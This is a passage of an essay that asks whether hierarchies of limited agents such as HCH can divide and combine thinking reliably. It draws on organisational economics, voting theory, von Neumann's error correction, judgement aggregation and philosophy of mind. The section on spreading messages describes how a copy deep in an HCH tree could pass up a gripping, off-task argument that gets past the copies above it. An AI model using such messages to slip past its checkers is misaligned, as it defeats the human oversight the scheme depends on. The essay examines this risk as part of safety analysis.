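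The group does better because, with 512 managers, the best project has to survive only ten comparisons, but it may face hundreds with a single manager. More levels improve the decision here, whereas in the tests of Qwen3-Coder they lowered performance by adding chances for errors. However, a single manager with a notebook could run the same knockout tournament and have the same 35% chance of choosing the best project. The improvement comes from the order of the comparisons, and the hierarchy lets people who can remember only one project at a time follow that order.

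Hierarchies can also help when decisions have to keep up with events. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, considers a headquarters that divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. Suppose there are 1,024 shops and each arithmetic operation takes a minute. If headquarters makes every decision, it uses figures 14 minutes old. If it divides the resource among 32 divisions, and each of these supplies 32 shops, the divisions can use figures only 9 minutes old. The number of operations rises by just 4%, from 3,073 to 3,201. But headquarters must now wait for the divisions' summaries, so its own figures are 18 minutes old.

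This problem separates completely because Van Zandt assumes that what one shop receives has no effect on another shop's costs. Headquarters can therefore treat a whole division as one large shop.

### When each step needs the last

No manager in Radner's example has to see another's subtotal before starting work, but in many tasks one member needs another's result first. Imagine a billion numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The task is to start at box 1 and follow the trail for 1,024 steps. A member who opens one box a minute needs about 17 hours.

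A thousand members would hardly be faster, because only the box just opened reveals where to go next. If the others opened boxes at random in the meantime, they would open about a million, a thousandth of the total, and could expect to find about one of the 1,024 that matter.

A billion members could do much better. Each takes one box, reads the number inside, and asks the member at the box with that number what number they have. They then know which box lies two steps ahead. Everyone repeats this with their new number and learns which box lies four steps ahead, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds of questions, the member at box 1 knows which box lies 1,024 steps ahead. If no two boxes contain the same number, nobody has to answer more than one question per round.

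The group cuts the time from 17 hours to minutes, but it asks 10 billion questions to save one person about a thousand steps. If the boxes had 100-digit numbers, there would be more boxes than atoms in the visible universe, and no group that could exist would finish the trail noticeably faster than one person.

NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of workers can solve in time that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's length. Addition is in NC, and so is following the trail if the problem includes a full list of what the boxes contain. P versus NC is the question of whether every problem in P is also in NC. The answer doesn't affect the trail with 100-digit numbers, because members can learn what is in those boxes only by opening them.

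Members of a group can do some research in parallel, such as testing 100 known compounds. A series of experiments in which each result determines the next has to be done in order. People who each have little time can still complete the series by taking turns if their notes are good enough, but adding more people doesn't make it finish sooner. HCH avoids this problem only because its replies are instant by definition.

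### Good divisions are scarce

Hora, Radner's managers and Van Zandt's headquarters all start with a workable division of the task. In 2022 John Wentworth argued that groups of people are bad at finding one. He presented this as a one-sided statement of his intuitions, and said his considered views were usually kinder.

Wentworth's main claim is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface is the boundary between two pieces of work, and what the people on each side must know about the other. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide production very well, but thinks people rarely find good new ways to divide a thinking task. He points out that anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money.

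One of his examples was the business owner and the lawyer. He had seen the same difficulty at work when product designers who couldn't code had to rely on engineers. Firms have long had good reasons to solve this problem, but he knows of no general solution.

Coordination is scarce too. A manager's instructions can't cover every case, so subordinates have to interpret them and may misunderstand what the manager wanted. Wentworth says this happens all the time in software companies, even when the manager explains the whole problem instead of dividing it up. In HCH, only the person at the top knows what the original question was meant to achieve. If the question's wording doesn't convey this, nobody further down can correct the misunderstanding.

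Recognising good work in an unfamiliar field is also hard. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a fake with a good reputation could ask an adviser, but they probably can't tell which advisers can judge experts either. Adding more advisers leaves the same problem of choosing whom to trust. Wentworth therefore regards this as a limit on what HCH can do, not just on how efficiently it can do it.

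These claims rest mainly on Wentworth's own experience working in growing companies. This is some evidence, but nobody measured how often people missed good ways to divide the work. An experiment in which people passed programming problems from one person to the next went much as he expected, but Shah, who is more hopeful about HCH, had also predicted trouble.

Statistics about companies don't bear directly on factored cognition. One participant in the discussion said that the sale value of start-ups rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A hundred people can do more in a month than one person can, but Wentworth said the important question is whether they can do this when nobody does a large part of the work.

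He doesn't need to show that most tasks resist division, because a plan for making AI safe by dividing up the work would have to divide very many subproblems, and even one that people can't divide could ruin the result. Assembly lines are therefore weak evidence for the plan, since they show only that some tasks divide well.

### Leaky abstractions

An engineer in the same discussion thought that dividing a design causes problems because all abstractions "leak." An abstraction is a simplified description of a component that lets others use it without knowing how it works inside. It leaks when the hidden details matter anyway.

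On the engineer's projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once somebody realised that the users needed something slightly different. Somebody therefore had to understand all of these areas at once, so the engineer read laser specifications, sketched algorithms and asked about users' needs, even though others could have done each job better.

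Ten people could still design a better device than any one of them alone. But they had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge of the project largely overlapped. The engineer was sure that the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose it takes 20 hours to learn what everyone on the project needs to know. Ten people with 200 hours each then have 1,800 hours left for the design. If 100 people have 20 hours each, the total is the same, but learning uses all of it. In Radner's hierarchy, learning what others have done takes very little time, because a subtotal takes a minute to read whether it covers two figures or 500.

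The device is not what Simon calls "nearly decomposable", because the links between its parts are about as strong as the links within them. This is one engineer's experience, and someone else might have found a better way to divide those projects. The calculation also assumes that every member needs the same 20 hours of background. The case for HCH depends on most members needing only a few sentences of it.

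### Messages that spread

Even if a group finds a good way to divide the work, its members still have to choose which answers to pass on. Wentworth worries that this favours messages people like to repeat. For example, a copy near the bottom of an HCH tree might ignore its question and reply, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the copies above find the argument compelling, they will pass it all the way up.

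In a tree where each copy consults ten others and the bottom row has a million copies, such a message from the bottom row has to get past five copies to reach the top. If ten copies in the bottom row send one, and each copy above passes it on 80% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets through. If the messages are dull and copies pass them on only 20% of the time, the chance is about 0.3%. A larger tree produces more unusual messages, so the ones that reach the top are likely to be more gripping.

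The result resembles Christiano's self-repeating "virus", but here no one has bad intentions or needs to design it. People could also unintentionally help a bad answer spread. Wentworth thinks they tend to leave out evidence against their own conclusions, and a conclusion is easier to pass on when that evidence is missing.

The same process would favour true messages if members were good enough at recognising them. The danger is greatest where members can't check a claim, for example because they see only a small part of the problem. Wentworth was much more hopeful about a version of HCH whose members could run experiments. He also expected copies of himself to watch for this danger, though he wasn't confident they would succeed. He gave no measurements of the effect's strength, and the percentages above are only an illustration.

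### Would copies do better than colleagues?

Wei Dai, though generally sceptical about HCH, thought Wentworth relied too much on existing institutions. Real employees have different interests, even if most of them consciously try to help, whereas the copies in HCH all want the same thing. Real employees are also expensive, but HCH can add more coordinators if coordination is scarce.

Wei Dai supported the first point with economic theory. Economists usually explain why firms exist, and why markets are inefficient, by assuming that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in their models would disappear. Radner's model is an exception, because its managers can't eliminate delay even though they have no interests of their own and do exactly what they are told.

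Wentworth answered that most of the start-ups where he had worked, with about 20 people each, had plenty of coordination problems despite little selfishness or competition for credit. He thinks the main difficulty is getting information to the people who need it. For instance, people can learn from prices what their actions cost others, which is useful even if everyone has the same goal.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a small unit of infection risk. Most of the negotiation stopped. The residents had been honest with each other before, but had no quick way to weigh the value of a walk to one person against the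 risk to another.

Wei Dai accepted this, but replied that conflicting interests make matters worse by giving people a reason to distort the prices. The start-ups and the house show that shared goals aren't enough to make coordination easy, but not how much of the trouble in a large organisation would remain if everyone shared the same goals.

A theorem limits the second point, about free labour. Van Zandt and Radner describe a case in which it is best for a single manager to make each decision, even though additional managers cost nothing. When events move quickly, a manager learns more from today's newspaper than from a subordinate's summary of the past five days, and doesn't have time to read both. The theorem doesn't apply to HCH as long as its question stays the same while the copies work. But however many copies there are, each copy with an hour to work still has to choose between reading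 reports and thinking.

Wentworth also observed that organisations don't spend most of their budgets on coordinators, although one might expect them to if adding more coordinators kept helping. He then weakened this argument by suggesting that managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence.

Shah added that a group of copies could use much better procedures. If a procedure takes ten hours to learn, teaching it to 1,000 employees takes 10,000 hours, but a group made up of 1,000 copies of one AI model needs to teach the model only once. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if HCH depended on it, HCH's supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people right away.

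Another participant suggested that HCH could spend 99% of its effort on checking. The person at the top could pass the question, unchanged, to a scientific community of copies, with rival teams and critics. Wentworth replied that the person at the top would still have to know how to make this checking useful, and that an observer couldn't tell whether the group had overlooked an important question without already knowing the question. The other participant thought that a carefully chosen team with good tools would probably work out what precautions to take. Neither had evidence on this point, which Wentworth agreed was close to their central disagreement.

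Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about the effect of size. Shah pointed out that if every copy asks two questions and the tree is 100 levels deep, the group has about 2^100 members, which might allow strategies that no human organisation can use. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by saying everything might change at some enormous size.

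Shah agreed that the argument from size works only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the smaller groups that form it. Small differences compound across levels. In a tree with 100 levels, a 1% improvement at each level makes the whole tree do 2.7 times as well as one member, while a 1% decline at each level makes it do only 37% as well.

Shah imagined that a coalition of Shahs would do much better than one, provided they had time to practise a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought that a small team of Wentworths would also do far better than he does, but that they would avoid bureaucracy and wouldn't use very many copies. So they agree about small teams, where both have experience, and disagree about larger sizes that nobody has observed. Wentworth distrusts even his own picture, because he suspects that most people believe an organisation of their own copies would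 avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

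## Can many judgements be combined into one that is reliable and consistent?

Shah's argument from size works only if groups get better as they grow. A 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gives conditions under which this happens for one simple kind of group work, voting on a yes-or-no question.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose that *n* people vote, where *n* is odd, and that each is right with probability *p*. Their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong says nothing about the others. The chance that exactly *k* voters are right is

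C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* gives the chance that the majority is right. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 43.2% chance that exactly two are right and a 21.6% chance that all three are, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

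Under Condorcet's theorem, if each voter is more than 50% likely to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is about 98%. If each voter is less than 50% likely to be right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, and 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a wrong majority about 98% of the time.

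The theorem covers only the choice between two answers that somebody has already supplied. Ten thousand average physicists could perhaps have voted reliably on whether general relativity was better than Newton's theory, but voting would not have produced the field equations.

Adding less able voters can also make a majority vote less reliable. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote among the three is right only about 79% of the time. The group would do better to let its best member decide, but Wentworth thinks people often can't tell who that is.

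### Errors that members share

Independence is hard to achieve, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other may still have heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods and sat in the same noisy room. Whatever misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest.

Suppose that the shared evidence is helpful in nine cases out of ten, and each voter is then right 62.5% of the time. In the tenth case it is misleading, and each is right only 37.5% of the time. Overall each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority does much worse than Condorcet's formula predicts:

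| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

With enough voters, the group is almost certain to follow the evidence, so it is almost certainly wrong whenever the evidence misleads. No number of voters brings the error rate below 10%.

Among cases with the same evidence, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent, so the theorem could be applied to each kind of case separately. But the voters would then have to be right more than half the time in every kind of case, including those where a witness lies convincingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these assumptions of independence and competence are almost never reasonable together. Under a more modest theorem, larger groups still do better as long as helpful evidence is at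 least as common as equally misleading evidence, but their accuracy usually approaches a ceiling below 100%.

Copies of one person share almost everything that leads people to make the same mistakes. Combining the answers of a million Hughs would correct errors caused by slips of attention, but not those caused by a false belief that Hugh holds. Voting among copies of a language model has the same problem. When members pool their sources in discussion before a vote, they reason from more evidence but become more likely to make the same mistakes.

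### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A single vote at the end does little to make a long computation reliable, because errors will have spoiled most runs by then. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to correct errors along the way.

His first example is a device that stores one bit by repeatedly copying it. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping the bit, the bit is right only about 57% of the time after 100 copies, and with further copying this falls towards 50%, the same as a coin toss.

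Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into a part that reports what at least two of them say. The voting part also makes mistakes, with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time. One round of voting reduces the error rate to 3.7%, and a second, which votes on three such results, reduces it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it to just over 1%. It can't fall below ε, because the last part to act fails with probability ε. If ε is 20% instead, the error rate rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, then 31%, and continues towards 50%. Voting adds more errors than it removes once ε exceeds 1/6.

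Building a whole machine this way takes far too many parts. Each extra stage of the computation roughly triples the number, so 160 stages need about 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann therefore designed a system that needs fewer parts and carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on, "no" if at most 7% are on, and a malfunction if the share is in between. After every operation, extra parts mix the lines at random and recombine them, which moves the bundle back towards all on or all off. With perfect parts, a bundle with 90% of its lines on would come out with about 96% on.

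This design works only if each part fails less than 1.07% of the time. Von Neumann estimated that if each part fails 0.5% of the time, a bundled operation would malfunction about 3% of the time with 1,000 lines, a few times in a million with 5,000, and less than once in a billion with 10,000. In one of his examples, increasing the bundle from 14,000 lines to 17,500 made the system about 1,600 times as reliable.

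This largely repairs the HCH proofs, which assume that no copy ever makes a mistake. A group of error-prone clerks could carry out a very long computation reliably, but they would have to do perhaps tens of thousands of times as much work. That factor grows slowly with the length of the computation.

Clerks comparing two digits can easily keep their error rate below 1%, but people judging whether an argument is sound may not. Von Neumann also assumed that parts fail independently, though he thought it more realistic that they don't. If a confusing question misleads every member who sees it, most of the lines in the bundle will carry the same wrong answer, and the correcting stage will spread that answer to more of them.

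### Different members or able ones?

If shared errors are the problem, a group might gain by choosing members who think differently, even if each is weaker alone. Hong and Page (2004) tested this with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In the model, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent searches for a high value using a list of three jumps. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three jumps leads to a higher value. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can improve on the same point.

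Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten chosen at random. With jumps of up to 12 points, the random group averaged 94.5 and the best group 92.6. With jumps of up to 20, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5. The best agents tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places. In groups of 20, the gap shrank to about one point because the best group was more varied.

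They also proved a theorem, which assumes the following:

- No agent ever moves to a worse solution.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every point except the best solution, at least one agent is not stuck.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a random group beats a group of the best for some group sizes. In the proof, agents are drawn at random from a fixed set of types, with repeats allowed. A large enough random group will contain every type, so it will always find the best solution. The group of the best is picked from a far larger pool, so its members will all be copies of the single best type, which sometimes gets stuck.

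The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In her counterexample to the theorem, two dead ends have equal values, and agents only move the group back and forth between them. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the corrected version trivial. With six types of agent, the theorem compares 50 random draws, which almost certainly include all six types, with the best 50 of 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly 50 copies of one agent, so it is no surprise that the random group wins. An employer choosing among applicants is in a different situation, because the applicants aren't copies of one another.

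Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness rather than diversity, because groups she chose to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than a typical random group. These groups may have done worse partly because the measure counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same jumps.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but thought her point about randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended the original explanation. Others have sided more with Thompson. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends her criticism. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes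 that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The simulation is a poor test of ability in any case. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so a group lost little ability by including weaker agents. And because each value is random, no agent can know anything about where good solutions lie. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more diverse than groups of experts when the landscape is rugged enough (neighbouring solutions differ sharply in value) and there are many possible ways to search it. On smoother landscapes, groups of experts can do better. Research on real tasks is also mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than ability when people estimate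 a quantity, but less for hard technical problems.

One part of Hong and Page's argument doesn't depend on any of this. If members can build on each other's results, the group gets stuck only where every member would. But the members must also be able to recognise an improvement. Every agent in the simulation can see the exact value of any point, whereas Christiano's one-day authors can't tell which of two explanations of curved spacetime is better.

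### Three judges and a contract

Most thinking involves several connected questions, and a group can then contradict itself even if all its members are perfectly consistent. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with more than one judge. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use their example of a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and otherwise not. The three judges disagree:

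| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent. But most judges hold that there was a valid contract, most hold that the defendant broke it, and most hold that the defendant is not liable.

This is the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

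The contradiction can also build up over time. A political party might vote for lower taxes in January, more defence spending in June, and against cutting anything else in September. A relay of members who each decide one question runs the same risk.

Members with little memory could easily miss the inconsistency, because any two of the court's three majority judgements are compatible. For example, a contract can be valid and the defendant not liable if there was no breach. A member who can compare only two judgements at a time would find nothing wrong, even after checking every pair.

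### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

Majority voting isn't specifically to blame. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining the judgements of two or more people can meet all of a short list of conditions. The questions must include at least two separate claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. Three of the conditions concern the group's judgements:

- *Completeness*: for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its denial.
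- *Consistency*: it never accepts both.
- *Deductive closure*: if the claims it accepts imply another claim on the list, it accepts that one too.

The other three concern the rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions that rational members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

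The proof relies on anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so two claims with equal support must get the same verdict. In the court, let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "there was a breach". P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three.

If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "P and Q". If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, since it has rejected its denial. That is also inconsistent, because "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected.

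The argument also holds for larger groups with an odd number of members, because one can add pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims. In a group with an even number of members, "P and Q" and its denial can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The same reasoning rules out two-thirds majorities, unanimity and every other rule based on counting.

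The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a better-known theorem about combining rankings, such as voters' preferences among candidates. A companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), compares the two results.

### Ways out, and their costs

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. If it gives up systematicity, it can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. The workers would adopt a plan that all of them oppose.

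Members may also disagree about which claims are the premises. Someone who is more confident that the defendant isn't liable than that there was a breach could start from the verdict and conclude that there was no breach. So whoever decides what the group votes on can sometimes decide the result.

Condorcet's theorem gives a strong argument for voting on premises, though. Suppose 101 members are each right 60% of the time about each of two premises, all errors are independent, and both premises are true. The group gets both right about 96% of the time. But an individual member gets both right only 36% of the time, so a direct vote on the conclusion succeeds only about 0.2% of the time. If one or both premises are false, a direct vote does slightly better than voting on the premises. Splitting a question can therefore make a group much more reliable overall, provided its members can agree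 on how to split it.

Giving up anonymity means letting some members count for more. The extreme case is a dictator, whose opinions become the group's. A milder version lets a board or chairperson step in only when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit think many companies work roughly like this. The drawback for a group of limited agents is that somebody has to understand the conflict, so the group's consistency depends on how much that person can take in.

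A group can also stay consistent by leaving some questions open. If there are *k* linked claims, it can accept a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members do. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects any accepted claim, so even if different members reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. That member's opinions are consistent, so the accepted claims are too. The court has three claims, so it would need more than two-thirds agreement, which means all three judges. The judges are not unanimous on any claim, so the court could not reach a verdict. With 100 linked claims, the group would need more than 99% agreement. List and Pettit warn that such a group would usually be unable to act.

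Members might instead discuss the questions until their disagreements take a simpler form. Suppose they can line up from left to right so that, for each claim, all its supporters stand on one side of all its opponents. If there is an odd number of members, majority voting then gives consistent results, because the person in the middle is always in the majority. The group may be more reliable than most of its members, but its opinions on these questions are exactly those of the person in the middle. Discussion also can't guarantee that opinions will line up this way.

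The group could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from what it accepts. List and Pettit think its judgements would then be too irrational to guide action.

### One agent without one brain

In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), the same two philosophers conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right. It needs beliefs and aims that fit together, and the ability to act on them. Voting separately on each question does not guarantee that they fit together, but an organised procedure can. In one procedure they discuss, members vote provisionally on each new claim and compare the result with what the group has already accepted. If the two conflict, the members decide together what to give up.

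The resulting beliefs still depend entirely on the members, but one can't determine the group's opinion on a claim from the members' opinions on that claim alone. The court that votes on premises holds the defendant liable even though most of its judges don't consider the defendant liable. To predict such a court's next judgement, an observer needs to know its earlier judgements and its procedure as well as what the judges think.

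In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that a single agent is whatever is committed to rational unity, that is, to resolving contradictions among its beliefs, ranking its aims and acting on the result. Having one body or one brain is neither necessary nor sufficient. Several people with a common project can form a single agent if they deliberate from one shared point of view, and one human being who pursues separate projects from separate points of view could be several agents.

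Rational unity comes in degrees, since no person is fully consistent. For a large group of limited agents, even a modest degree may take a lot of work. A set of 100 linked yes-or-no claims has 2^100 possible combinations of answers, and nobody knows an efficient general method for checking whether a set of commitments can all be true together. A person faces the same problem, but a group must also bring together conflicting commitments, which may be held by members who have never seen each other's work.

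Rovane's account doesn't require an agent to have unity of consciousness, which means that a person's experiences at a moment all belong to one subject. A court could be one agent in her sense even if it had no conscious experience.

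## Does thinking need a single subject?

Many philosophers would deny that a court can think, however consistent its judgements are. They hold that a thought must belong to one thinker, so several thinkers who each have part of a thought do not together have the whole. Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, traces this argument from Plotinus in the third century to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth. Its defenders often wanted to prove that the soul is not material, since material things have parts, but if the argument works, it also rules out groups that think.

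### The words of a verse

Immanuel Kant set out the best-known version in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in a passage called the Second Paralogism. A paralogism is a piece of faulty reasoning, though Kant thought this one looked strong enough to call it "the Achilles" of arguments about the soul. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a thing with parts has a thought, each part has a piece of the thought, and only all the parts together contain the whole.
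2. Pieces of a thought in separate beings never add up to a whole thought. If several beings each have one word of a verse in mind, nobody has the verse in mind.
3. So nothing with parts can think.
4. I think.
5. So I, the thinking subject, have no parts.

Kant objects that nobody can prove the second premise. It doesn't follow from the concept of a thought. The motion of a body combines the motions of all its parts, and nothing in the concept rules out that a thought could likewise depend on many things acting together. Experience can't prove the premise either, because it shows only how things are, not that they must be that way.

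He also explains why the premise seems so convincing. To imagine another thinking being, I have to put myself in its place and attach my own "I think" to its thoughts. I can't divide that "I" among several beings. But the "I" is simple only because it contains no information about what it stands for. It could stand for something with many parts, much as a single dot on a map can stand for a city of a million people.

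Kant undermines a proof that thoughts need a subject without parts, but he doesn't show that several beings, each thinking one word of a verse, could together think the whole verse.

### Twelve men and a sentence

The psychologist and philosopher William James gave the argument its most quoted form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he attacked the theory that a mind is a sum of many tiny feelings. He asked the reader to imagine giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, James wrote, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence."

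James bases this on a general claim that things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres produce a joint pull because they are attached to the same tendon. If they came loose, each could contract as hard as before, but they would produce no joint pull. When hydrogen and oxygen form water, the atoms stay the same, and only their effect on other things, such as skin, is new. A hundred feelings likewise remain a hundred feelings, and if a feeling of the whole group arose, it would be a hundred-and-first.

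He compares the mistake to a schoolchild's error in algebra. The squares of 3 and 4 add up to 25, but the square of 3 + 4 is 49. Similarly, a thought of *a* and a thought of *b* don't add up to a thought of *a* and *b* together, because neither thought contains any awareness of the other.

James's conclusion is narrower than the example suggests. In a footnote, he leaves open that a higher state of mind can arise when lower ones come together, and denies only that it is the same thing as the lower ones. A group could therefore have a mind of its own on his account, in addition to its members' minds. But he thinks it obvious that no such mind exists and that phrases like "public opinion" are figures of speech.

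Nineteen years later James gave up even the narrower conclusion. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909) he reports that he had struggled with the problem for years and filled hundreds of sheets with notes. He never found a mistake in the argument, but decided that reality goes beyond what this kind of logic can capture. Few philosophers would accept that as a solution.

The twelve men never speak, which is an unusual handicap. If each man whispered everything he had heard to the next and added his own word, the twelfth would know the whole sentence. This works only if the thought is small enough for one member to hold, so it wouldn't help Christiano's one-day authors with general relativity. But the men can answer some questions without passing on the words. To find out whether the sentence has an even number of letters, each man only has to tell the next whether the count so far is odd or even,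 and nobody has to think the whole sentence.

### Parts that have no mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, took the opposite view from Kant's Achilles. He held that a mind consists of many "agents", each doing something so simple that it requires no thought.

One of Marvin Minsky's examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End decides when the tower is high enough. Add relies on agents that find a block, get it and put it in place, and these rely on simpler ones that see, grasp and move. Builder itself only turns other agents on and off and doesn't know how to build a tower, but the whole system does, in the sense that it builds towers.

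The best argument for this view is that an explanation of thinking has to end with something that doesn't think. Suppose someone explains how a person understands a sentence by saying that an inner subject takes in all the words. We can then ask how the inner subject understands them. If the answer appeals to another subject inside the first, the same question applies to that subject, and the explanation never ends. If it appeals only to parts that understand nothing, Minsky is right that the parts of a mind don't need to think.

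James had faced a similar difficulty. He considered a "pontifical" brain cell that receives the effects of all the other cells and has our consciousness attached to it. But he knew of no cell in that position, and a cell consists of molecules, so the same problem would arise within it. In 1890 he thought a soul was the least objectionable solution. By 1909 he thought that saying a soul combines our sensations explains no more than saying that a man has lived to eighty because he is an octogenarian.

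A brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and none of them thinks a verse on its own. Anyone who believes that people think with their brains must therefore reject some step of the argument about the verse.

The brain proves that at least one arrangement of mindless parts can think, but it doesn't show that people who exchange messages can form a mind. Minsky himself wrote that the agents must be joined "in certain very special ways". Having suitable parts is not enough, since the same atoms can make up a living rabbit or a bucket of soup.

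People also pass messages much more slowly than nerve cells. If each nerve cell fires once a second and each signal reaches 7,000 other cells, the brain delivers about 600 trillion signals a second. A billion people, each delivering one message a second, would need a week to imitate one second of this activity. They would also need to know which cell connects to which, and nobody has that information for a human brain. So the comparison with the brain supports the idea that some group of simple members could think, but it gives hardly any reason to expect that HCH or a company could.

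### The Chinese room

Searle published his Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows only English sits in a room with a huge rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the symbols the rules specify, and passes them back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but the man has no idea what any of the symbols mean. Searle concludes that following a program, however good its output, isn't enough for understanding.

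The usual objection, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper he works on. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, so it doesn't matter that the man doesn't. Nobody expects a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese either.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

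Defenders of the systems reply can say that one head would now contain two systems. If somebody asks the man in English what he had for breakfast, he will describe his own breakfast. If they ask in Chinese, the answer will come from the rules and may describe a different breakfast, and he won't notice. What he says in English is therefore poor evidence of what the other system understands. This defeats Searle's claim to have proved that the system understands nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand something.

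How the rules work should matter too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies by looking up the current one. Nobody could build it, because if each word in a 1,000-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the machine would have to store 10^1000 conversations. If it did exist, it would pass for an intelligent speaker for an hour. But the people who decided which conversations were sensible would have done all the thinking in advance, and Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence.

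Clerks who run someone else's program are in much the same position as this machine. But if the members of HCH work out for themselves how to divide a question, at least some of the thinking happens within the group.

### A nation that imitates a mind

Block used his best-known example, a nation, to argue against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. On this theory, pain is the state that injuries cause and that leads to effects such as wincing and wanting it to stop. So anything organised the same way would feel pain, whatever it was made of.

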